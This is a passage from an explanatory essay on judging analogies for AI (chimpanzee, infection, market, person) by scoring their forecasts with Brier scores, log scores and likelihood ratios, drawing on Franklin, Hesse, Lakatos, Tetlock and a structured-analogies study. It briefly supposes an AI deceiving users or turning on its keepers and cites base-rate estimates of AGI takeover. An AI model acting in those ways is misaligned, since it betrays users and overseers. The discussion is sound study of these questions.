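# How to Score Competing Analogical Frames by Their Predictive Track Record

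## What an analogical frame is and how it yields forecasts

An analogical frame is a sustained comparison between a poorly understood thing and a better understood one, which people use to reason about the first. For example, some people liken an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks for users to an evolved animal, such as a chimpanzee raised in a human home. They expect that once the system is strong, it will show drives that did not come from its upbringing. Others liken a fault in such a system to an infection, and expect it to pass from one system to another on contact. Someone who compares AI to a market expects ability to build up across many firms that specialise and trade, with no single system far ahead. Someone who compares the system to a person expects it to have a character, and to act in an unfamiliar situation as a person of that character would.

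Some of these expectations conflict. One way to decide between them is to check which of the forecasts people drew from each frame came true. A forecast here is a statement about an outcome its author did not know at the time, and it must be clear enough for others to judge true or false later.

The machine being compared is usually a language model, which is a neural network: a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the network processes text from books, websites and computer code, and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The error is large when the fragment that did come next had a low probability. Engineers use a method called gradient descent to calculate whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and then move the parameter a little in the direction that lowers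 it (new value = old value − step size × slope of the error). They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The resulting network can continue almost any text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, then let it produce answers and reinforce the ones that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This stage also uses gradient descent, but to reduce a different quantity.

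### Source, target and mapping

An analogy compares a familiar thing, its source, with an unfamiliar thing, its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the analogy as a one-to-one mapping between the two, in which each object, property or relation used from the source has one counterpart in the target. The mapping can be partial. In the infection frame, a faulty AI system corresponds to a patient and a message between systems corresponds to a contact, but a fever needs no counterpart.

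In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse described an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Relations across a row are similarities and differences between the two. Relations down a column connect features within one domain, as when contact with a patient causes illness. An inference needs both kinds of relation, because one similarity between the source and target supports another only if the features involved are related in the source.

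Hesse sorted the rows of such a table into three kinds, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which billiard balls are the source and gas molecules are the target. Shared properties, such as mass, make up the positive analogy. Differences, such as the colour that billiard balls have and molecules lack, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains whatever is true of the source but still unknown for the target.

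Forecasts come from the neutral part of the analogy, because people already know whether the other parts hold. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse looks to the neutral part because people know more about the source than about the theory's subject, so extending the analogy suggests ways to extend the theory.

Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning is a small example with a known result. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the noise, and the power to melt metal and kill animals. He also knew that sharp metal points attract the electrical fluid, but not whether they attract lightning.

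| Laboratory electricity (source) | Lightning (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives light, moves crookedly, cracks, melts metal | The same | Positive |
| Jumps a gap of inches | Jumps from a cloud to the ground | Negative |
| Sharp metal points attract it | Unknown in 1749 | Neutral |

Franklin thought lightning and electricity probably agreed in this as well, since they agreed wherever anyone could compare them, and he added: "Let the experiment be made." He proposed putting an insulated iron rod on a high tower, from which a person should be able to draw sparks when a thundercloud passed. According to E. Philip Krider in *Physics Today* (2006), a retired soldier following Franklin's design drew sparks from a tall rod during a storm at Marly-la-Ville in France on 10 May 1752. Krider adds that Franklin was not the first to make the comparison, since almost every experimenter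 who had described electric sparks had mentioned lightning at some point. Franklin's contribution was to pick out an unknown row of the table and propose a way to check it.

The same row led to a second forecast, which did worse. Because a sharp point silently drains a charged object in the laboratory, Franklin supposed that pointed rods would probably draw the electricity out of a cloud before it could strike. Most authorities now hold that a rod instead fixes the place where lightning strikes and leads the current safely into the ground. Franklin had allowed for this possibility too, but built the first rods for the weak currents of silent discharge, with links that hooked together. Silent discharge from a point usually carries less than a few hundred microamperes, while a lightning strike carries tens of thousands of amperes, roughly a hundred million times as much. Reports of melted tips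 and burst links led Franklin to a sturdier design in 1762. The negative part of the table included this difference in size from the start, but it harmed only the second forecast. This is a reason to judge a frame one forecast at a time and to ask which differences matter for each.

Many analogical arguments don't produce a forecast. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they have inhabitants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a conclusion can mean that the hypothesis has some degree of probability, or only that it merits investigation. No outcome can refute a claim of the second kind. Finding Mars lifeless, for example, would not show that Reid had been unreasonable to wonder. Many analogical claims about AI are of this second kind,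 and they have no track record to examine until someone attaches a probability or at least a definite outcome to them.

### Other ways to judge an analogy

Psychologists and philosophers more often judge an analogy by its structure. In *Analogy*, Dedre Gentner (2025) describes a process called structure-mapping, in which people match the relations that the source and target share. They prefer systems of relations connected by causes or mathematical laws to isolated matches. If something else in the source is connected to that system but has no known counterpart in the target, people infer one, which is called a "candidate inference". Gentner's criteria are that these inferences be consistent with the mapping, not contradict what people already know about the target and, if there is a goal, be relevant to it. Gentner notes that an inference can meet all these criteria and still be false.

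There is good evidence that adults judge an analogy sounder when its two sides share a connected system of relations (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993), but these judgments can be wrong. For example, microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. By this standard, the analogy should give more support to life on Mars today than in the distant past. Yet cold is an obstacle to life, and ancient Mars was probably the better place for it.

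The philosopher Paul Bartha's stricter test requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred one, and no known difference in the target that would break that connection. This would rule out many loose comparisons, but people can apply the test only with what they know at the time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the regular series of frequencies that a vibrating body produces. The connection was clear in the source, and nobody yet knew of a difference that ruled it out in atoms, so the analogy would arguably have passed. Quantum theory later explained the spectral lines in an entirely different way.

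An analogy can also be useful for explaining things. Teachers compare electric current to water in a pipe so that students can reason about voltage as if it were pressure. But teachers already know how circuits behave and choose the comparison to fit. Fitting a frame to known facts is called accommodation, and it is much easier than forecasting.

Lawyers and policy researchers study how analogies affect decisions. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has. Maas traces their influence through five stages, from invention and academic study to the regulatory agenda, policymaking and the courts. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured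 law-and-order measures. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, although most of them still favoured law and order. The virus metaphor gave them no evidence about which measures would reduce crime.

Similar effects appear with AI. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans gave for AI over twelve months. The warmth and competence implied by people's metaphors predicted how much they trusted and used AI, beyond what their demographics predicted. Over the same period, the metaphors came to imply more warmth and less competence, even though the models were becoming more capable. Popular metaphors may therefore be useful for forecasting how people will use AI but unreliable for judging its capabilities.

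Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose or set of values. This seems right for the comparison itself, but the forecasts people draw from it can be as wrong as any others.

### The case against AI analogies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about its risks. He accepts that analogies help to explain a concept or convey a picture, but he argues that listeners mistake the picture for a model of how AI works when no such model exists. Speakers also choose their comparisons selectively. Someone who wants to suggest that a carefully raised AI might still turn on its keepers can mention a chimpanzee, but a golden retriever is also raised among people and suggests the opposite. Similarly, AI training can be compared with human evolution or with what a person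 learns in a lifetime. Barnett would replace these analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself.

Research on memory gives this objection some support. When people look for a comparison, they tend to recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to argue for a course of action in a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen. 70 per cent used the film when the scenario also looked like it, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot that writes in the first person closely resembles a person on the surface, which may be one reason the person frame comes to mind so readily.

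Critics of Barnett's position reply that people facing a new thing have little besides analogies to start from, since nobody can examine an AI system that does not exist yet. Barnett expects AI systems to improve gradually and take up roles in society that people have shaped for them, and presents this as an extension of current trends. But someone still has to decide which trends will continue and in what form. That decision also rests on informal judgment, and an explicit analogy at least lets others see where the judgment came from. To counter selective choice of analogies, some of these critics suggest stating a rival analogy alongside one's own and explaining why one's own fits better.

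The reply is persuasive for systems very different from today's, but weaker for existing models, which researchers can test directly. Barnett is right that picking the chimpanzee or the retriever proves nothing. But the two frames can imply different predictions about something observable, such as how often a model trained to be honest will deceive its users in a setting unlike its training. If supporters of each frame put a probability on the result beforehand, we can judge the frames by the accuracy of those forecasts rather than by which animal is more vivid.

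### Analogies and reference classes

Barnett also allows past cases to be used as members of a reference class, which is a set of past cases of the same kind as the new one, in which one can count how often some outcome occurred. The resulting frequency, called a base rate, is the single number carried over to the new case, whereas an analogy usually carries over the inner workings of one source. In practice the boundary is a matter of degree. The more room there is to dispute which cases belong in the class, the closer the exercise comes to analogy.

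Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries to quantify several familiar analogies for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. One common analogy likens it to the arrival of a more intelligent species. For this analogy, the paper estimates what share of existing species die out when a newly capable one appears, using figures such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived and the island birds lost to invasive mammals. The estimates range from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 per cent and their weighted geometric mean is 0.52 per cent, so the choice of average alone changes the answer about thirteenfold.

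Other classes give very different numbers. Grouping AGI with asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and other proposed causes of human extinction gives a highest estimate of 0.056 per cent over fifty years. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and stresses that it relied on many judgment calls.

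Sceptics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that favours it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but answers that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is itself informative. The counts also show which comparison a worried or an unworried person has to rely on. Here, the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, the higher the estimated danger.

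A base rate of this kind can serve as a baseline, a simple forecast made without the frame. Someone who likens AGI to a cleverer species presumably has more in mind than the average fate of species. They may think, for example, that AGI will compete with humans for land and energy, and that this makes extinction more likely than the base rate suggests. The analogy contributes this extra reasoning, which is useful only if forecasts that use it are more accurate than the base rate alone.

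## How to turn forecasts into a score for a frame

To find out whether a frame improves on a base rate, someone has to turn the arguments people made from it into probabilities and compare those with what happened. The order of the work matters, because it is easy to favour a frame by taking a step too late, for example by choosing the questions once the answers are in. The steps are:

1. Fix a dated text and its author. The claim that AI training is like evolution has no date, and its supporters can always say that they meant something else by it. Franklin's list of 1749 has one, so anyone can check that he wrote it before the experiment at Marly.
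2. Write down the steps from the analogy to the forecast. In Franklin's case, sharp points attract the electrical fluid in the laboratory; lightning consists of the same fluid; the far greater distance and charge make no difference; so a pointed rod on a high tower will draw sparks from a thundercloud. The claim about distance and charge does not come from the analogy, which is easy to miss until someone writes the steps out.
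3. Choose a rival frame and a baseline. The rival should be one that somebody seriously holds. The baseline can be a base rate, a continued trend or, on a yes-or-no question about which nobody knows anything, a probability of 0.5.
4. Assign each outcome a probability under the frame, under the rival and under the baseline.
5. Set the test for true and false: the event, the deadline and the record that will settle the matter.
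6. Resolve the questions. The people who decide what happened should not know which outcome each frame favoured.
7. Score.

Anyone can follow this order when the outcome hasn't happened yet, as with the 2025 forecasts of how slowly AI would spread. With older texts, somebody has to assign the probabilities and set the tests after the fact, which causes many of the difficulties discussed below.

### The scoring formulas

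The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. Write p for the stated probability of an event and x for its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For n questions:

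Brier score = [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²] / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 but can state any probability q. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is smallest when q is 0.7. If the gap were not squared, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, and the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain, with q equal to 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Without this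 property, a comparison of frames would tend to favour the one with the most confident supporters.

The log score is also strictly proper. The course notes *Scoring Rules* credit it to the statistician I. J. Good. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

A higher log score is better, and the best possible is 0. The Brier and log rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 has a Brier penalty of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9, but the log scores are −4.6 and −2.3. A failed forecast of exactly 1 has a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset, so it is unwise to read "will certainly happen" in an old essay as a probability of 1 unless the author plainly meant it.

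According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. Researchers also disagree about whether better forecasts should get higher or lower scores, so it helps to check the direction before comparing published figures.

The likelihood ratio compares two frames directly. It is the probability of what happened under frame A, divided by the probability of what happened under frame B. Let a₁ be the probability under A of the actual outcome of question 1, let b₁ be the same for B, and so on. If the questions are independent, the probabilities multiply:

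likelihood ratio = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) / (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a quotient is a difference. So:

ln(likelihood ratio) = (ln a₁ + … + ln aₙ) − (ln b₁ + … + ln bₙ)

The first bracket is A's summed log score and the second is B's. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds of A over B by the likelihood ratio to account for the results.

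### An invented example

Suppose two frames lead to different probabilities for five events, of which the first three happen. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Frame A | Frame B | Happened? | Squared gap, A | Squared gap, B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
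| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.55 for A and 1.20 for B, so the Brier scores are 0.11 and 0.24. The probability of all five outcomes together is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.1512 under A, and 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.035 under B. The likelihood ratio is 0.1512 / 0.035, or about 4.3 in favour of A. The summed log scores are −1.89 and −3.35, and their difference of 1.46 is the logarithm of 4.3.

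A baseline of 0.5 on every question has a Brier score of 0.25 and gives the five outcomes a probability of 0.03125. Frame A gives them a probability about 4.8 times as high. Frame B's is only 1.1 times as high, so using B was barely better than flipping a coin. Without the baseline, B would seem useful, just less so than A.

Question 5 does not help to tell the frames apart, because both lead to the same probability and the ratio is 1 whatever happens. It still adds 0.25 to each Brier sum, and a long list of such questions would make two very different frames look similar. Only questions on which the frames disagree are worth asking.

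A ratio of 4.3 is modest. A reader who began with even odds would now give A a probability of 81 per cent, but one who began at ten to one against A would only reach 30 per cent. A different outcome on one question could also have reversed the result. If the event in question 3 had not happened, its ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.5 instead of 0.9 / 0.5, and the total would have fallen to 0.48, with B ahead. Anyone who follows the economist Robin Hanson's rule of using only tools that have forecast well has to decide how long a record must be, and five questions is short.

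### Why forecasts can count for more than accommodation

Karl Popper thought that a theory should get credit only for predictions that could easily have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to the contrast he saw between Einstein's general relativity and the theories of Marx and Freud. Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis seemed able to explain any event, because their supporters could adjust the explanation afterwards. General relativity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could measure during the eclipse of 1919.

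The likelihood ratio already gives more credit for predictions that are risky in something like Popper's sense. If an event has a probability of 0.1 under the baseline and 0.8 under the frame, and it happens, the ratio is 8. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, the ratio is only 1.04, so the event is weak evidence for the frame. Popper would not have drawn the Bayesian conclusion, since he denied that evidence can make a theory probable.

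The philosopher Imre Lakatos, an early follower and later critic of Popper, objected that scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and are often right to. If the Earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Astronomers saw no such shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for their instruments to detect until 1838.

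Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters do not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes gave no reason to expect, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. One of Lakatos's examples of success is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return. His example of degeneration is Marxism. Its supporters expected the working class to become poorer and the first socialist revolution to come in the most industrial society, and they added explanations when neither happened.

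People use analogical frames much as Lakatos described scientists using research programmes. The comparison is the hard core, and the assumptions about how to apply it form the protective belt. A scorer can handle revisions by dating each version of the frame and testing it only on later outcomes. Earlier misses stay on the record, but the frame can still recover, as Lakatos allowed for research programmes. His own treatment of Marxism falls short of this standard because he chose the failed predictions after they had failed and did not list what else Marxists had forecast.

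In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a more specific reason to prefer forecasts. Observations contain random error, and a theory adjusted to match them very closely will probably match the error too. This overfitting makes the theory worse at predicting new cases. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to known observations, is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

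One guard is a formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how well a model will predict new data:

estimated predictive accuracy = ln Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters fits some data with a log probability of −12, and a winding curve with six parameters fits with −10. The curve fits better, but its score is −16 against −14 for the line, so the line should predict better. (These numbers are invented too.)

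Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. If we can calculate Akaike's score for both theories, it does not matter who predicted what. If we cannot, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. We usually cannot calculate the score for analogical frames. A person who compares AI to an animal can choose the species, the features that carry over and the differences that matter, and nobody knows how to count these choices as parameters. Successful forecasts are therefore more valuable as evidence for an analogy than for a statistical model whose parameters we can count.

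Some philosophers reply that it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary", because a hypothesis that someone proposes before seeing the data usually has other reasons behind it, and those reasons are what support it. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that timing matters in itself. He asks whether anyone needed the evidence to set some adjustable part of the theory. For example, astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This still supports his theory, because it follows directly if we watch the planets from a moving Earth that sometimes passes them. Earth-centred astronomy could produce the same motion only by adding smaller circles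 to the orbits and adjusting them to fit.

This reply seems right, so old evidence can count if nobody tuned the frame to it. That is hard to show in practice, because an author who knew a fact may have shaped the analogy around it without noticing. A dated forecast avoids this problem, since nobody has to investigate what its author knew and when. A good solution is to accept old evidence when the steps from the analogy lead to it without any choice that depended on the answer, and to report it separately from true forecasts.

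*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that accommodation can be better evidence than prediction in one respect. A scientist who already had the data when forming a hypothesis is less likely to have manipulated the data to suit it. Someone who has publicly made a forecast has a motive to see it come true, which is a reason to have other people resolve the questions. But a frame still deserves less credit for matching the answers if its supporters fitted it to them.

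### Vague and silent frames

Most people who argue from analogies write that something is "likely" or has "a fair chance" instead of stating a probability. In one experiment, people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to score such texts. Researchers extract every unconditional forecast from a document, keeping close to its wording. Several readers then independently write down the probability they think the document implies for each forecast, regardless of their own beliefs. Separate raters, who have seen neither the document nor these numbers, research whether each event occurred.

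Lehner and colleagues tried this on 14 documents about politics and security, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, and found 237 forecasts. Three people read all the documents. Where all three gave a probability, the correlation between their answers was 0.70, although one reader's average was 0.71 and another's 0.62. When two raters both judged whether an event had happened, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. The researchers could settle 187 of the forecasts. Of the 51 events to which the documents implied a probability of about 0.9, 41 happened.

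These results suggest that vague texts contain enough information to score, but that a small difference between two frames could come entirely from how readers interpret the texts. A sensible check is to recalculate the likelihood ratio separately with each reader's numbers. If different readers' numbers favor different frames, the text is too vague to be used to choose between them.

Sometimes a frame's supporters cannot derive a forecast from it for a particular question. If the scorer leaves such questions out, the frame faces an easier test than its rival. It is better to give the frame the baseline probability on those questions, so that it neither gains nor loses against the baseline, and to report how often this was necessary. A frame with excellent results on three questions and no forecast for the other thirty may be correct, but it is not much use as a guide.

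### Questions chosen afterwards, and questions that overlap

Someone who knows the outcomes can make almost any frame look good by choosing which forecasts to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of this problem in statistics, which Kish discussed in 1959. Researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. They found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance.

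Scoring every forecast in a document stops the scorer from choosing among them, but the author has already chosen which forecasts to include. Writers leave out obvious forecasts and tend to mention what they expect to happen, so 61 per cent of the settled forecasts that Lehner and colleagues examined had implied probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of 0.75 would have an average gap of about 0.37 between forecast and outcome, which looks little better than the 0.5 that anyone can get by always answering 0.5. Lehner and colleagues therefore consider error scores meaningful only for comparing sources that answered the same questions.

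The remedy is to have someone who favours neither frame write one list of questions, before the outcomes occur if possible, and to score both frames on every question. If the questions must come from the frames' own texts, the list should draw on both. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used a related design. It took events from expert analysts' reports, inferred the reports' probabilities for them using the method of Lehner and colleagues, and compared these with a crowd's forecasts of the same events. This let the experts write in their usual way.

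Overlapping questions also distort the score, because multiplying probabilities assumes that, under each frame, the outcome of one question tells us nothing about the next. Suppose someone adds nine rewordings of question 1 from the invented example. The ratio for that one event rises from 1.6 to 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, although nobody has learned anything new. Less extreme overlap is common. Whether a company's revenue doubles and whether it hires many more staff are separate questions, but the same boom could cause both.

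If the frame is detailed enough, the scorer can ask for conditional probabilities. The probability of two outcomes together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, however closely they are related. If the frame is not detailed enough, the scorer can group related questions and count one from each group. In the invented example, if questions 1 and 3 are two versions of the same question, dropping question 3 reduces the ratio from 4.3 to 2.4.

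### Which assumption failed

Attribution is harder because no forecast follows from an analogy alone. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction shows there is an error somewhere among the premises, but not where it is. His example involved two analogical frames for light, as a stream of tiny projectiles and as waves in a medium. The projectile theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the waves. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, Duhem denied that the result refuted the projectile frame, because the forecast also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles.

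Probabilities make the problem more manageable. Suppose a frame gives an event a probability of 0.9 if some extra assumption is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that before the outcome the frame's supporters thought the assumption 60 per cent likely. The frame's overall forecast should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the event does not happen, the frame had given that outcome a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.5 for a baseline of even odds, so the frame loses by a factor of about two. It would have lost by a factor of five if its supporters had been certain of the assumption. The miss also lowers the probability of the assumption, given the frame, from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.26, or about 0.23.

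So the supporters may reasonably blame the assumption, but only to the extent that they doubted it beforehand. That is the reason to write down the steps early and, if possible, put a probability on each. Some assumptions can also be tested separately. In Franklin's case, someone could have measured how much current a point discharges silently, without waiting for lightning to melt a rod. If two rival frames rely on the same doubtful assumption, comparing their forecasts reduces its influence but may not remove it.

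Hits need the same scrutiny, because a person who reasons from an analogy usually also knows a good deal about the target, and a correct forecast may come from that knowledge. One way to check is to give similar people the same facts without the analogy and ask for their probabilities. If they do equally well, the hits should be credited to the facts rather than the analogy.

### When people disagree about what a frame implies

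Two people can accept the same analogy and derive opposite forecasts from it. If the scorer picks one derivation after seeing the outcome, the score is worthless. A better method is to give several people the original text and ask each of them to privately write out the steps of their derivation and a probability, without telling them the outcomes.

In the study by Lehner and colleagues, three readers inferred probabilities from written forecasts, and two raters judged whether the forecast events had happened. For a statement in a 2007 estimate about Turkey eliminating a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the readers inferred 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the raters disagreed about whether it had happened. For the statement that Syria would continue to shelter Iraqi Baathists, the readers inferred 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and both raters said it had happened. These probabilities and ratings are enough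 to tell that only the second forecast is usable, without arguing about what the text means.

Deriving a forecast from an analogy takes more judgment than reading a stated one, so people's forecasts will probably differ more. Their average is a fair summary of the frame, but it can make the frame look more accurate than most of the individual forecasts derived from it. If two people derive 0.9 and 0.3 for an event that happens, their squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25. The squared gap for their average forecast of 0.6 is only 0.16. The scorer should therefore report both figures. It would also help to compare these forecasts with those of a group given the same facts but no analogy. If the two groups' forecasts have the same average and are equally spread out, the analogy has not changed what people expect.

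It is hard to hide outcomes from readers when the events are famous. Eleven of the documents that Lehner and colleagues used were several years old, so the readers might have known what happened and adjusted their numbers towards it. To check for this, the researchers had the same readers work on three documents from 2011 before the forecast period was over. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.31 for these and 0.38 for older documents from the same publisher, whereas hindsight would have made the gap smaller for the older documents. But the gaps for the three documents ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, so the comparison is weak evidence. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know little about the subject.

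### How experts defend a view after a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts for fourteen years and collected more than ten thousand of their predictions about 57 countries. He found that "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, forecast less accurately than "foxes", who draw on many. Hedgehogs resemble people who rely on a single frame, and Tetlock recorded how they explained their misses.

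*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes several of these defences. Experts often said that their prediction had nearly come true and should not count against them, but hardly anyone made the same excuse for others whose predictions had failed. Some experts said that they had "made the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. People who began confident of their forecasting ability ended up sounding like radical sceptics about whether anyone could forecast at all.

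Some of these defences may be true in a particular case. An event can come close to happening, and a forecaster who said 0.8 should expect to be wrong one time in five. But the scoring already allows for this, because a forecaster who said 0.8 loses much less when wrong than one who said 0.99. The "right mistake" defence confuses how likely an event is with how much it would matter. A person can give a disaster a probability of 0.1 and still spend a great deal on preventing it, without claiming it will probably happen. Someone who believes a subject is unpredictable can say so beforehand by forecasting the base rate.

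Misremembering a forecast makes the defences easier to believe. Lehner and colleagues expect a forecaster who wrote "a fair chance" to remember it as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. Recording the forecast as a number in a dated text prevents this. If an allowance for near misses still seems reasonable, the scorer can apply it to both frames and recalculate the scores. Tetlock adjusted the scores in the hedgehogs' favour in several ways, and the foxes remained ahead.

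## Experts forecasting conflicts from past cases

Tetlock's experts could reason however they liked, whereas Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts forecast better when they have to use analogies systematically. Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most similar site. But Milford Haven had not operated long enough for anyone to know whether it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

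In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method, an administrator writes a short description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as they can, notes how each resembles and differs from the new situation, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also marks which listed outcome is closest to how each case ended. The administrator then applies a fixed rule that takes the outcome of the expert's highest-rated case as the forecast. If cases tie, the forecast is the outcome with the most support from that expert's analogies.

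One completed form concerned a telecoms company's hostile takeover bid. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the option in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so that option became the forecast.

### The eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong describe the experiment in full in their 2004 working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. They used eight real conflicts, disguised most of the past ones, and discarded the answers of experts who recognised one. To find experts, they emailed ten public mailing lists, the lists of two organisations, a university's political science department and 15 other people. They chose lists likely to include many specialists in conflict or forecasting, and sent people only the conflicts that seemed relevant to their field. Otherwise,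 they relied on recipients to judge their own expertise.

Some experts filled in the analogy form, while others only picked an outcome, which Green and Armstrong call unaided judgment. Five people who knew what had happened rated how well each option matched it, and a forecast counted as correct if it was the option with the highest median rating. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

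| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telecoms company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Professional players threaten to strike for 55% of revenues | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| An employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
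| A manufacturer under political pressure considers new plants | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| An appliance maker offers a supermarket chain an unusual deal | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Two countries move troops to their border over a new dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
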